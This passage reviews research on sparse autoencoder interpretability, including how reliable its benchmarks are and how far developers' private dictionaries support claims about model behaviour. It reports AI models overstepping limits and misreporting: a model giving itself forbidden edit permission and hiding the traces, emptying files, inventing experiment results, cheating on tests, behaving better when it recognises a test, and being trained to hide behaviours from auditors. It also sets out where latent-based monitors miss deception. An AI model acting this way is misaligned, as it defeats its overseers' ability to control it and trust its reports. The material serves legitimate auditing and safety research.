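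Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, disagreed with the team's reading of the result. He thought that even an SAE that decomposed activations perfectly might not produce probes that transfer better. In his view, the experiment tested whether classifiers work better when they depend on a few sensible concepts, which isn't a question about SAEs. He thought a fairer test would be to have a person read the labels and decide which latents a classifier may use. He had used this approach to stop an occupation classifier from relying on gender, though he accepted that deleting gendered words also did well on that task.

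One of the DeepMind researchers replied that he would have been happy with results slightly below the linear probe's, but that a large gap meant the SAE had failed to find the right concept. He added that the probing result was only one of several reasons the team changed its priorities.

Marks is right that a failed probe doesn't prove a dictionary is bad, but the experiment does test the narrower claim that a single latent represents harmful intent. No single latent came close enough in Gemma Scope's original dictionaries, and only some came close after training on chat data. The pruning test by Kantamneni and colleagues resembles the one Marks prefers, with o1 in place of a person, and the pruning helped only a little.

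In a 2026 position paper, *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, Peng, Movva and colleagues argue that SAEs may be less effective for acting on known concepts but are especially good at discovering unknown ones. The question-mark latent is an example of such discovery. After it led the team to the flaw in the data, they could check the prompts directly, so it no longer mattered whether the latent would work on other text.

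### New combinations of familiar concepts

Text can be unfamiliar even if every concept in it appeared in the SAE's training data. Suppose that data includes lies about money and honest medical texts that mention money, but no lies about medicine. Medical content is then a reliable sign of honesty in the training data, and a detector that learns this shortcut will fail on lies about medicine.

Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, trained SAEs on artificial data in which they knew the true concepts and their directions. They withheld certain combinations of concepts during training and then tested the SAEs on those combinations. The SAEs failed to recover the concepts, and more training data didn't fix this.

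To find out why, the team replaced the SAE's encoder with a slower method that searches for the best sparse combination of latents separately for each input. With the true directions, this method was about 97% accurate at predicting whether a concept was present in new combinations, even with 10,000 concepts. With the directions the SAE had learned, it did hardly better than the SAE's own encoder, so the main fault lay in those directions.

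Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's example shows how a wrong direction can go unnoticed. Scaled to length 1, their mixed direction, $0.6A + 0.4B$, has a dot product of 0.83 with concept A and 0.55 with concept B. If the encoder points the same way, the latent also responds to B, but this causes no false positives in the training data because B never occurs there without A. On new text where B occurs alone, the latent fires at two thirds of its strength on A alone, and a user would take this for a weaker case of A.

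Linear probes also failed on new combinations in these experiments. Barin-Pacela and colleagues explain this with results from compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering sparse signals from few measurements. Suppose there are $d$ possible concepts and $k$ are active at once. Leaving out constant factors, a nonlinear method can recover them from about

$$k \ln\frac{d}{k}$$

dimensions, while a linear method needs about

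$$\frac{k^2}{\ln k}\,\ln\frac{d}{k}.$$

With a million concepts and 100 active at once, recovering all the concepts requires roughly 920 dimensions with the nonlinear method and 20,000 with the linear one. A typical language model has about 4,000. A linear probe can still detect a single concept, as the probe for harmful intent did, because this limit applies only to recovering all of them.

It is uncertain whether the same explanation holds for language models. On eight text classification tasks with Gemma 2 2B, an older way of learning dictionaries averaged 95.8% accuracy, compared with 95.6% for linear probes and 94.6% for a TopK SAE. But the test texts were of the same kind as the training texts, because no public benchmark withholds known combinations of concepts in natural text. On the artificial data, the older method beat linear probes on new combinations when the data had up to 500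 concepts, but it too learned poor directions when there were thousands.

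## How reliable are the tests used to judge these dictionaries?

Some of the usual tests can't distinguish good dictionaries from bad ones, and others can do so only when the difference is large. SAEs with partly random weights have scored nearly as well as fully trained ones on several tests, and SAEs trained on language models with random weights have received good interpretability scores. These results undermine the argument that a high score shows that a latent is one of the model's own features. They also undermine some criticism of SAEs, because critics rely on many of the same scores.

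### What SAEBench measures

Karvonen and colleagues built SAEBench because developers mostly judged new designs by how well they reconstructed activations at a given L0. An SAE of unlimited width could score perfectly on that measure without explaining anything, because it could give every input its own latent and reconstruct activations perfectly at an L0 of 1.

| Test | What it measures |
|---|---|
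| Loss recovered | How well the model still predicts text when the reconstruction replaces its activations |
| Automated interpretability | Whether a language model can use a latent's label to predict when it fires |
| Sparse probing | How well a k-sparse probe recognises concepts such as professions or languages |
| Absorption | How often first-letter latents stay silent because other latents have taken over |
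| RAVEL | Whether editing latents can change one fact (the country Paris is in) and leave another alone (the language spoken there) |
| Unlearning | Whether suppressing latents removes knowledge of biology but not of other subjects |
| Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | Whether removing a few latents stops a biased classifier from using, say, gender to guess a profession |
| Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) | Whether removing one class's latents harms the probe for that class more than the probes for other classes |

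The team ran these tests on more than 200 SAEs of seven designs, with about 4,000 to 65,000 latents and an L0 between 20 and 1,000. Better reconstruction at a given L0 did not reliably improve the other scores. At an L0 below 100, BatchTopK SAEs reconstructed best and Matryoshka SAEs were among the worst. Yet Matryoshka SAEs led on five of the eight tests at commonly used L0 values. ReLU SAEs reconstructed worst, but at an L0 above 200 they had the best score for probes that used a single latent.

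Karvonen and colleagues warn against combining the tests' scores into one number. They also point out that tests that use labelled concepts cover only a small fraction of a dictionary's latents.

### SAEs with random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, asked how much an SAE has to learn to get a good score. They trained ordinary SAEs on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B alongside three restricted versions:

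- With a frozen decoder, the latents' decoder directions stay at random values, and only the encoder learns.
- With a frozen encoder, the encoder directions stay random. Training can change only the thresholds and the decoder.
- With a soft-frozen decoder, each decoder direction can move, but its cosine similarity to its random starting direction has to stay at 0.8 or above. The encoder learns freely.

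These are the results for BatchTopK SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with an L0 of 160:

| Version | Variance explained | Probe with 1 latent | Probe with 5 latents | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

The fully trained SAE scored 0.90 on automated interpretability and the soft-frozen one scored 0.88, compared with 0.50 for guessing. The frozen encoder did much worse, with only about 30% of its latents scoring above 0.7.

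According to the paper's abstract, the baselines "match" fully trained SAEs, but this comparison uses whichever restricted version scored best on each test, such as the soft-frozen decoder on RAVEL and the frozen decoder on probing. No single version comes close to the fully trained SAEs on every test. Across all the layers and designs, the fully trained SAE was significantly better in all 30 comparisons of reconstruction, 21 of 30 for probes with one latent and 20 of 30 for RAVEL. With three seeds per version, the lack of a significant advantage in the remaining comparisons doesn't show that the versions were equal. The most troubling result for SAEs is that the soft-frozen decoder was never significantly worse than the fully trained SAE on RAVEL.

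### How much a soft-frozen SAE can learn

A cosine similarity of 0.8 leaves more room to learn than it may seem to. If $r$ is a latent's random starting direction and $u$ is any direction at right angles to it, the latent can move to

$$d = 0.8\,r + 0.6\,u.$$

Training can make $u$ point at a concept, which gives the latent a similarity of 0.6 to that concept. Two random directions in Gemma 2 2B's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance that any latent can point exactly at a given concept is below $10^{-315}$, but a latent can be useful without an exact match.

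Their stricter versions are better evidence. When they raised the limit to 0.95, a latent's similarity to a concept could reach only about 0.31. Variance explained fell to 0.69, but the RAVEL score fell only to 0.68 and the one-latent probe score only to 0.64. These two scores therefore depend little on how far the decoder directions can move.

The probing and interpretability tests use only information about when latents fire, which comes from the encoder. An SAE with a frozen decoder still has a trained encoder, so a good score on these tests doesn't mean that it learned nothing. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) shuffled the decoder of a Gemma Scope SAE so that every latent added some other latent's direction. The SAE's probing score went from 0.858 to 0.857, and its interpretability score stayed at 0.790.

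Chanin also tested an SAE with a random encoder and decoder, and a threshold chosen to match the original SAE's L0. It scored 0.744 on probing, 0.694 on interpretability and 0.291 on RAVEL, where the trained SAE scored 0.697. Training clearly helps, but someone who saw only the probing score might think it came from a mediocre SAE instead of a random one. The random SAE can score this well on probing because, among 16,384 random latents, a few will correlate with almost any concept.

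Some of the ties on RAVEL are also uninformative. The score averages how often an edit changes the intended fact and how often it leaves other facts alone, so an edit that did nothing should score about 0.5. At two of the three layers that Korznikov and colleagues tested, the fully trained SAEs scored only 0.51 to 0.53. The restricted versions nearly matched them at those layers because edits made with any of the SAEs had little effect.

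Comparing SAEs trained from different seeds also suggests that ordinary SAEs learn more than soft-frozen ones. Suppose two soft-frozen SAEs with different seeds each turn a latent as far as possible towards the same concept. Each latent then has a similarity of 0.6 to the concept, and the rest of its direction comes from its own random start. The similarity between the two latents is about 0.6 × 0.6, or 0.36, which is below the usual cutoff of 0.7 for a shared latent. Delisle and Tan found that ordinary SAEs for Gemma 2 2B shared 58% of their latents. Those latents must have moved much further from their starting directions than a soft-frozen decoder allows.

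Korznikov and colleagues say their results count against the tests rather than against SAEs, and the evidence supports that reading. They recommend that developers of new designs also train the three restricted versions and report the gap between these and the full SAE on each test. Training each of their own SAEs took about 12 hours on one graphics processor, so the check takes little compute for an SAE of that size.

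### SAEs trained on random language models

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues randomised the language model instead of the SAE. They replaced the weights of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters with random numbers of a similar size, then trained TopK SAEs on the activations. Another language model labelled 100 latents from each SAE and used the labels to predict where the latents fired.

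In the largest model, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped. They differed more in the smallest model, and Bricken and colleagues had earlier found a clear difference for one-layer models. As a control, Heap and colleagues fed the trained model new random numbers for each token, so even repeats of the same word had unrelated inputs. The labels then predicted firing barely better than chance.

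The control suggests that the random models did so well because they still turn each word into a consistent list of numbers, which lets an SAE learn a latent that fires on that word. In a randomised 6.9-billion-parameter model, for example, latent 180589 fires on "tasks", including the tasks of mitochondria in a cell. All its top examples contain that word, but its label makes it sound like an abstract concept, describing nouns for tasks, responsibilities or jobs, often in a professional context.

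To tell simple latents from more abstract ones, the researchers measured how many different tokens each latent's strongest activations were spread over. In the trained models, this spread increased in later layers, while in the randomised models it tended to stay at one or a few tokens. Only the trained model had latents that fired on many different tokens and still had accurate labels. SAEs find something in a trained model that they don't find in a random one, but the average interpretability score doesn't show it. A developer who wants to claim that a latent represents an abstract idea should show that it fires on different words for that idea.

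### Which scores are mostly noise

Chanin ran SAEBench's tests five times on the same Gemma Scope SAE, changing only the test's random seed. He used the variation in scores to calculate how far apart two SAEs' scores must be for a single run of each to show a real difference. He also trained 35 SAEs on artificial data and measured the correlation between their scores and how closely their decoder directions matched the true features. A correlation of 1 means a test ranks the SAEs perfectly, and 0 means its ranking is unrelated to the true one.

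| Test | Score | Smallest reliable difference | Correlation with the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probing, 113 tasks, 1 latent | 0.763 | 0.004 | Not tested separately |
| Probing, 5 datasets, 1 latent | 0.722 | 0.035 | 0.48 to 0.70 |
| RAVEL | 0.706 | 0.004 | Needs a real language model |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.016 | Needs real text |
| SCR, 10 latents removed | 0.174 | 0.031 | 0.65 |
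| SCR, 500 latents removed | 0.351 | 0.086 | −0.64 |
| TPP, 10 latents removed | 0.025 | 0.039 | −0.03 |

SCR and TPP are the least trustworthy tests. At their standard setting of ten latents, the smallest difference that TPP can reliably detect is larger than the score itself. SCR ranked a perfect dictionary, built from the true features, below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs, although its results in the table look better than TPP's. When Chanin removed 500 latents, both scores fell as an SAE's training progressed, as if training made the SAE worse. He recommends that researchers stop using both tests.

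Even the better tests often can't separate similar SAEs. Chanin trained four variants of a Matryoshka SAE from three seeds each, and could distinguish the variants with confidence on only seven of 34 scores. Four of those seven measured reconstruction. On several others, including probes with 16 latents, a different variant scored best for each seed. A developer who tests each variant once and publishes the best one may therefore have picked it only because of a lucky seed.

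Chanin helped to build SAEBench, the benchmark he was criticising. But his artificial data came from *SynthSAEBench*, which he also co-wrote, and other tests might do better on a different kind of artificial data.

### What happens when the true features are known

*SynthSAEBench* represents 16,384 artificial features in 768 dimensions. Some features form hierarchies, some tend to occur together, and some are much rarer than others. Matryoshka SAEs did best among the SAEs, with an average F1 of about 0.88 for detecting the feature closest to each latent. Logistic regression probes, which were trained on labelled examples, averaged 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features.

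The paper argues that an SAE design that fails on this benchmark is unlikely to work on a real language model, because every artificial feature is a single direction, as SAEs assume. That is reasonable, but the benchmark makes the task harder by giving each SAE only 4,096 latents. This leaves three quarters of the features without their own latent, so some mixing of features is unavoidable.

The benchmark also shows that reconstruction can improve while the latents get worse. Matching pursuit SAEs choose latents one at a time, each time taking the one that best fits the part of the input not yet reconstructed. They reconstructed inputs best, but their latents matched the true features poorly. When the researchers packed the features into fewer dimensions, reconstruction improved further and the match got worse. These SAEs seem to use accidental overlaps between the features' directions to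 improve reconstruction.

Korznikov and colleagues found a larger gap in their own artificial data, which had 3,200 features in 100 dimensions. Their SAEs had a latent for every feature and the correct L0. Three of the four designs explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, nearly all of them common ones. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. Random directions in 100 dimensions typically overlap about five times as much as they do in Gemma 2 2B, so the recovery rate on a real model could be quite different.

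The two papers disagree about which design is best. Korznikov and colleagues also ran their SAEs on the *SynthSAEBench* data, where Matryoshka recovered the features worst. They averaged over all the true features, including those without a matching latent, while *SynthSAEBench* averages over matched pairs, and the training settings differed too. Neither paper settles which design to use, but both support the claim that good reconstruction doesn't guarantee good latents.

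### How a weak test can mislead in either direction

Averages can hide faults in the latents that matter most. Zhang and Wang measured each latent's dominance, meaning its share of the total activation on a token. In the typical SAE, the ten latents that fired most often supplied 7.8% of the total, and in some SAEs they supplied more than 30%. The most dominant latents were also less interpretable and more likely to duplicate one another. SAEBench's interpretability test samples 1,000 latents at random, so for a dictionary with 65,536 latents, only about one run in seven would include any of those ten. Variance explained can also hide faults when one direction dominates the activations.

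Weak tests can also exaggerate faults. Karvonen and colleagues reported that most designs got worse at separating concepts as they got wider, based partly on falling SCR scores. That part of the evidence is weak because SCR can give a better dictionary a lower score. The absorption scores also support their finding, and Chanin's audit didn't cover those. A probe with one latent also penalises a dictionary for splitting a concept in two, even if both latents are accurate and easy to find.

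The poor probing results of Kantamneni and colleagues are harder to dismiss as noise, because SAEBench later adopted their 113 tasks and the resulting probing test was the most reliable of those Chanin examined. A test that gives consistent results can still be biased, for instance by the choice of layer.

Ablation can provide direct evidence in favour of individual latents. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* used the weights of SAEs for Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B to find latents that should promote a group of related words. At each of 16 layers, the researchers removed 100 of these latents, one at a time, and compared the effect with that of removing another latent of similar strength. Removing the chosen latent changed the predicted word's score more in 88% to 100% of pairs. This is partly expected, since the researchers chose latents whose directions point towards those words.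 The result shows that these latents affect the model's output as predicted, but not that they fire whenever the concept is present.

### Which faults are shown directly

Researchers have demonstrated most of the reported faults in individual latents without using a benchmark score. But estimates of how common the faults are usually depend on a cutoff that someone chose.

| Fault | Direct demonstration | What depends on a cutoff |
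|---|---|---|
| Missed cases | The S latent is silent on "short", although the model uses the S direction there | The absorption rate |
| Split concepts | Separate latents fire on "l" and "L" | The number of concepts that count as split |
| Missing concepts | Adding a latent from a wider SAE reduces the error | The share of latents that count as new |
| Dead latents | A latent doesn't fire in a stated number of tokens | The share that counts as dead, if rare firing is allowed |
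| Dense latents | A latent fires on a large share of tokens | The number of dense latents, and how many fit each class |
| Dependence on the seed | A latent for court citations has no close counterpart in a second run | The share of latents that reappear |
| Failure on unfamiliar text | The living-room latent's AUC is much lower in French than in English | Very little, since AUC needs no cutoff |

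The share of latents counted as dead depends almost entirely on how "dead" is defined, while the share that reappear when the dictionary is trained with another seed depends much less on the exact cutoff. According to Chanin and colleagues, the thresholds for absorption also matter little. But whatever the threshold, an absorption rate measured on first letters can't be used as the rate for deception.

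## What have developers claimed from dictionaries that outsiders cannot inspect?

Anthropic and OpenAI have used latents from private dictionaries as evidence that a model recognised a test, concealed its actions or took on a "toxic persona". Outsiders can't test these latents the way they tested Gemma Scope's, because they would need both the SAE and the language model's activations. Neither company gives outsiders the activations of its closed models, so readers have to judge each claim by the checks the developer reports.

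### The newest readouts may not come from SAEs

In November 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, two versions of one model, and rated their risk of unsafe behaviour in high-stakes situations as low. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), the company draws on interpretability research along with monitoring during training, reviews of internal transcripts and external testing.

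One of its figures concerns evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that someone is testing it. An investigator with interpretability tools reviewed transcripts from Anthropic's automated behavioural audit, and a judge scored each one from 1 to 10. A score of 6 means the readouts connect the awareness to a concrete choice the model makes. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or higher on 43% of the transcripts, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1.

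The score is a judge's opinion of a transcript and its readouts. It involves no intervention on the model, so it doesn't show what drives the behaviour. cheema's *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), a LessWrong forum post that quotes these figures, objects that Anthropic offers little or no estimate of how the awareness changes Mythos 5.2's behaviour. The objection is fair, because if the model behaves better when it recognises a test, the audit makes it look safer than it is, and the 43% figure doesn't measure by how much.

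The scoring description that cheema quotes doesn't mention SAEs. Two months earlier, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, the company had examined the model's activations with a different tool, a natural language autoencoder (NLA). Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe how it works. One copy of the language model turns an activation into a written description, another turns the description back into an activation, and training rewards the pair for getting close to the original. (Subhash Kantamneni, who co-led the study of 113 probing tasks, now works at Anthropic and co-led this project too.)

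The argument for feature absorption doesn't apply to an NLA, because its text isn't a sparse list of latents. But NLAs share a more basic weakness with SAEs, which is that their training rewards reconstruction without requiring descriptions to be true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge this, and they checked their case studies with independent methods. They released trained NLAs only for open models.

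In one example from the Mythos 5.1 card, an early snapshot of the model wrote two strategies for a browser game and reported that one won decisively in its runs, though the chat had no tools for running code. The NLA described those tokens as the model inventing a story about an experiment it had never run. The transcript is enough to show that the result was made up, but only the NLA supports the claim that the model represented it as made up.

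Anthropic applied this pipeline to transcripts that its behavioural monitoring had already flagged as concerning. The results can therefore help explain suspicious conduct, but they can't show how often the readouts would also miss misconduct that the monitoring missed.

### Guilt and concealment in Mythos Preview

Anthropic's April 2026 claims about Claude Mythos Preview rested partly on an SAE. *White-Box Interpretability*, a set of outside notes on the system card, says that Anthropic trained the SAE on activations from about two thirds of the way through the model's layers, using a snapshot from post-training (the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant). The SAE's feature labels include "strategic manipulation", "avoiding suspicion" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing".

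Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* describes two of the cases. In one, the model injected code into a file to give itself permission for an edit it wasn't supposed to make, then removed the traces and called the removal innocent tidying. Representations of "strategic manipulation" and "concealment" were active, and a separate tool that puts activations into words described the step as a cleanup to avoid detection.

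In the other case, a user asked for a change that required deleting files but forgot to provide a deletion tool, so the model emptied the files instead. The representation for guilt and shame was active as it did this. Both cases seem to come from earlier versions of the model, and Anthropic is fairly confident that the model was trying to finish its task by unwanted means rather than pursuing a hidden goal.

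These claims are mainly about precision, meaning that the concept is present when the latent fires. The transcripts give them some support, since the model did remove its traces. The separate tool's description also supports them, though both tools were applied to the same model and could be wrong in the same way.

The guilt label is harder to verify. A latent that fires on stories about shameful acts might also fire on a command that any reader would see as improper. That would suggest that the model represents the act as wrong, which is the more modest part of the claim, but not that it has anything like guilt. A useful control would be to measure how often the latent fires when a user has explicitly allowed the model to empty the files.

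Searching a large dictionary for suspicious labels also produces coincidences. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 latents have labels suggesting misconduct and that each fires wrongly on one token in 10,000. A transcript of 1,000 tokens with no misconduct would contain about ten false firings. An investigator who already knows that the model misbehaved could easily find a false firing near the misbehavior.

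Anthropic narrowed the search with gradient attributions, which estimate how much each latent affects a chosen output. In the usual form, the attribution of latent $i$ is

$$A_i = f_i \cdot \frac{\partial m}{\partial f_i},$$

where $f_i$ is the latent's activation and $m$ is a number that describes the output, such as the model's score for a particular next token. The slope shows how $m$ would respond to a small change in the latent, and multiplying by $f_i$ gives a rough estimate of what ablation would do. This removes many coincidences, because a latent that fires without affecting the output gets a low score.

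A latent that doesn't fire has $f_i = 0$, so its attribution is also zero, however relevant its concept is. If a narrower latent has absorbed "concealment" in one kind of transcript, attribution will never identify the general latent there. It may find the narrower one, if that latent's label makes the connection clear. Attribution also ranks latents by their effect. Delisle and Tan did the same with ablation and found that the top latents in several open models were among the least reproducible. Outsiders can't check whether this is also true of Claude.

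Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview goes further than individual transcripts. One section covers representations that "mediate" destructive actions, which is a claim about what drives the model. Another covers the "dual role" of latents for transgressive actions, so Anthropic doesn't treat those latents as a simple switch for bad behaviour.

The company also used latents as monitors. *Section 4b*, from the same outside notes, describes an automated pipeline that periodically sampled transcripts from post-training and tracked latents for reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task as intended), deception, evaluation awareness and distress. When one of these latents fires, researchers can read the transcript to check whether the behavior is there. But if it never fires across thousands of transcripts, they have no flagged transcript to check, and how much the result should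 reassure them depends on the latent's recall (the share of real cases on which it fires).

### Steering towards and away from a latent

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* (September 2025) says that the company used mechanistic interpretability tools in its evaluation for the first time. When Anthropic steered the model against its representations of evaluation awareness, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose. This supports the claim that recognising tests made the model behave better during them.

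The same approach gave a different result on another Claude model. Anthropic took the steering directions partly from contrasting prompts and partly from SAE latents. Under steering, the model said less often that it was being tested, but it misbehaved about as often as before. Its good behaviour may not have depended on recognising the test, though some awareness probably remained, because steering only reduced how often the model mentioned a test.

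Either way, the intervention provides little evidence about recall. Steering uses a latent's decoder direction, while monitoring relies on its encoder, and the two may not match, as happened in Bal's toy model. A developer who wants to use a latent for both steering and monitoring has to test it for each.

OpenAI made a similar causal claim in *Persona features control emergent misalignment* (2025), by Miles Wang, Tom Dupré la Tour and colleagues. Emergent misalignment means that a model trained on a narrow kind of bad example, such as insecure code, begins to misbehave in unrelated conversations. The team compared SAE latent activations before and after such training and found that a "toxic persona" latent had become more active. Steering towards it made an ordinary model misbehave, and steering away from it reduced misbehaviour in the retrained models.

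Steering a model in both directions is stronger evidence than showing that a latent fires in the right places. The researchers also reported that the latent's activity could predict whether a retrained model would be misaligned, which is closer to a claim about detection. However, they tested this on models that OpenAI had made misaligned in known ways. A model may politely conceal a mistake without having a toxic persona, in which case the latent might not activate. OpenAI hasn't released the dictionary, so outsiders can't test it on other kinds of misbehaviour.

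These claims can all be true even if the latents are not the model's own units and the dictionary is incomplete. For example, steering along a direction can change the model's behaviour even if another training run would have divided that part of the activation space differently. That makes these claims easier to defend than stronger ones, and readers should be careful not to treat them as evidence for the stronger ones.

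### A classifier result that outsiders couldn't reproduce

Anthropic had reported that classifiers built on SAE latents could recognise text about biological weapons well, including unfamiliar text in some settings. Kantamneni and colleagues failed to replicate the advantage on open models, and they could not determine why because Anthropic's dataset was unavailable.

One possible explanation for the different results was that the two teams' probes used different tokens. Kantamneni and colleagues trained most of their probes on the last token, as most probing studies do, whereas Anthropic had combined latent activations from many tokens. Combining tokens could help because a concept that appears early in a passage may be only weakly represented at the end. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore tried multi-token probes too. SAEs looked promising at first, but improved methods without SAEs achieved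 similar results.

Several explanations remained possible. Anthropic's dictionary could have been better than Gemma Scope, or Claude could represent the concept in a way that an SAE can capture more easily. The biology task could favour latents because it depends largely on vocabulary. Anthropic could also have compared its latents with too weak an ordinary classifier.

Releasing the dataset alone would have helped explain why Anthropic's result differed from the public one. If Gemma Scope's latents had also beaten strong ordinary probes on it, the task would have been the likely reason. If they had lost, researchers would have looked next at Claude and its dictionary. A developer may have good reasons to withhold texts about biological weapons, but when both the data and the dictionary are private, critics can't tell a real difference from a weak baseline. The two results don't establish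 that Anthropic's was wrong or that the public one depended on a poor dictionary.

### Which public findings carry over?

Some faults come from training an SAE to be sparse, while others depend on its design or on the language model. How well the evidence from public dictionaries applies to those that outsiders cannot inspect depends on which of these causes the fault.

| Fault | Main causes | What to expect in a private SAE |
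|---|---|---|
| Feature absorption | The sparsity objective, where one concept implies another | Some absorption, though Matryoshka training can reduce it |
| Feature splitting | The sparsity objective and the width | Some splitting, and often more in a wide dictionary |
| Mixed directions | A limit on active latents that is too low for the data | Depends on the L0 and the model |
| Dead latents | Training method, and offsets in the activations | Anything from a few per cent to most of the dictionary |
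| Dependence on the seed | Sparsity design, width and amount of training data | Unknown without a second run |
| Unreproducible top latents | A dominant direction in the model, and how the developer handles it | Unknown without the model's activations |
| Dense latents | Signals that the model carries on most tokens, plus some artefacts | Probably some, in unknown numbers |
| Failure on unfamiliar text | The training text, the latent and the label | Has to be tested for each latent |

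Of the flaws found in public SAEs, absorption has the strongest case for carrying over to private ones, though the measured rate does not carry over. Absorption requires only a penalty on activity and one concept that never appears without another, and a more capable language model removes neither condition. A white lie is always a lie, just as "short" always starts with S. Ordinary training therefore favors a private SAE whose "white lie" latent fires on white lies while its "lie" latent does not.

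It can be hard to guess whether a private dictionary has milder or more severe design faults than the public ones. Its developer may have chosen L1 for more reproducible latents or TopK for better reconstruction, and readers can't tell which from an announcement that gives only the number of latents.

Faults that depend on the language model are even harder for outsiders to predict. Delisle and Tan found reproducible top latents in Gemma 2 but not in Qwen-2.5-7B, and Claude could resemble either model in this respect. Anthropic could check whether one direction dominates a sample of Claude's activations, which would take much less compute than training another SAE.

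### Private dictionaries may be better

Anthropic and OpenAI can fairly say that critics have tested other people's dictionaries. The companies' own dictionaries may be larger, newer and trained on more suitable text, and their researchers can steer the model that a claim is about.

A larger dictionary helps with concepts that a small one leaves out, but several faults were worse in wider public SAEs. A private dictionary with tens of millions of latents may have a latent for a rare kind of deception that Gemma Scope misses. It may also split deception among so many latents that none of them covers it well.

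Newer methods are a better reason for doubt. Matryoshka training already reduces absorption, and a developer may have private methods that work better, so outsiders who assume that a private SAE has the same faults as a 2024 release could be seriously wrong. But a developer who has solved the problem could publish an absorption rate, which would reveal little about how to build the model.

The training text also matters. Chat data improved Google's SAE probes. Anthropic trained its SAE for Mythos Preview on a post-training snapshot of the model, which should make it better suited to an assistant's transcripts than an SAE trained on a base model. But the model kept changing after the snapshot, so a latent that worked well on the snapshot needs to be checked again on the released version.

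Steering is the best of these replies when a developer claims that a representation drives behaviour. An outsider working on Gemma can't show that a direction in Claude has no effect, and a careful steering experiment on Claude is stronger evidence than any analogy from a smaller model. Steering is a much weaker reply when a developer says that its monitors found no deception, because it doesn't measure how often a latent fails to activate on what it is supposed to detect.

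### AuditBench

A developer might also argue that latents don't need high recall if they give an investigator useful leads. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a public dictionary. Several of the researchers work at Anthropic, including Samuel Marks, who had defended SAEs against Google DeepMind's negative result.

The team trained copies of Llama 3.3 70B to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, a secret preference for Russia's interests, or scepticism about laws to regulate AI. They made four versions for each behaviour, for a total of 56 target models. Two versions learned the behaviour from example conversations and two from documents describing it. Within each pair, the team trained each version not to confess using a different method.

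An AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, then investigated each target. It could always chat with the model and set its system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of a conversation), and in most conditions it had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and another language model judged whether any was right. The team ran every combination of target and tool 16 times.

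The SAE tool used Goodfire's dictionary. The researchers ran each target on 50 generic prompts and recorded the 50 most active latents at every token. A language model then discarded tokens where the latents had no common theme, and the agent received the rest.

SAEs gave little benefit on any type of target. With chat alone, the agent found the behaviour in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0% without looking inside the model. A second language model wrote many varied openings, and the target continued them as plain text with no chat format. Two similar tools reached 53.2% and 51.6%. Some tools lowered the success rate. Steering the target towards honesty reduced it to 22.3%, partly because the steered models produced false confessions.

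SAEs did help in one case. When the target was the model trained on documents and given the weaker training against confession, the agent found the scepticism about AI regulation in one of 16 runs with chat alone and in eight of 16 with the SAE tool. The latents pointed to AI governance and criticism of government, and the agent then asked about AI policy until the bias appeared. If the tool made no difference, a gap at least this large in its favour would arise by chance about 0.8% of the time. The result is weaker evidence because it is one of 56 targets, but the agent's use of the latents makes luck an unlikely explanation. Other tools did better on the same target, succeeding in 14 or 15 of 16 runs.

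In another case, a model had learned to cheat on impossible programming problems by writing code that handled only the test cases. The SAE tool returned a label about input and output formats in competitive programming, which is close to the hidden behaviour. But the agent asked general questions about puzzles and coding, and never tried a problem that would have exposed the cheating.

The result therefore depends on the dictionary, its labels, the filter and the agent, and a weakness in any of them can lower the score. A human expert with a better dictionary might do much more with the same kind of evidence. Goodfire had also trained its SAE on the ordinary Llama model, so some latents may have fitted the altered copies less well. But Sheshadri and colleagues note that such narrow training changes a small, interpretable part of a model's representations, which may make these targets easier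 to audit than a model whose bad behaviour developed gradually.

Given AuditBench's results, a developer who says that private SAEs help with audits has to show that an investigator does better with them than with good prompting tools and no SAE. A list of striking latents from a successful audit doesn't provide that comparison. AuditBench doesn't, however, show that Anthropic's private SAEs are useless for audits.

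### How much does a silent "deception" latent tell us?

The value of silence is easy to calculate once the recall is known. The following numbers are invented. Suppose that 10% of a set of transcripts contain deception, and that a latent labelled "deception" fires on 1% of the honest ones. If the latent stays silent on a transcript, the chance that it contains deception anyway is

$$P(\text{deception} \mid \text{silent}) = \frac{p\,(1-r)}{p\,(1-r) + (1-p)(1-q)},$$

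where $p$ is the prior chance of 10%, $r$ is the recall and $q$ is the false-alarm rate of 1%.

Suppose a latent meant to detect deception has 70% recall and a 1% false-alarm rate on familiar text. If 100 of 1,000 transcripts are deceptive, the latent doesn't fire on 30 of those or on 891 of the 900 honest ones. A transcript on which it doesn't fire therefore has a 30 in 921 chance of being deceptive, or 3.3%. If recall falls to 20% on unfamiliar text and nothing else changes, that chance rises to 80 in 971, or 8.2%.

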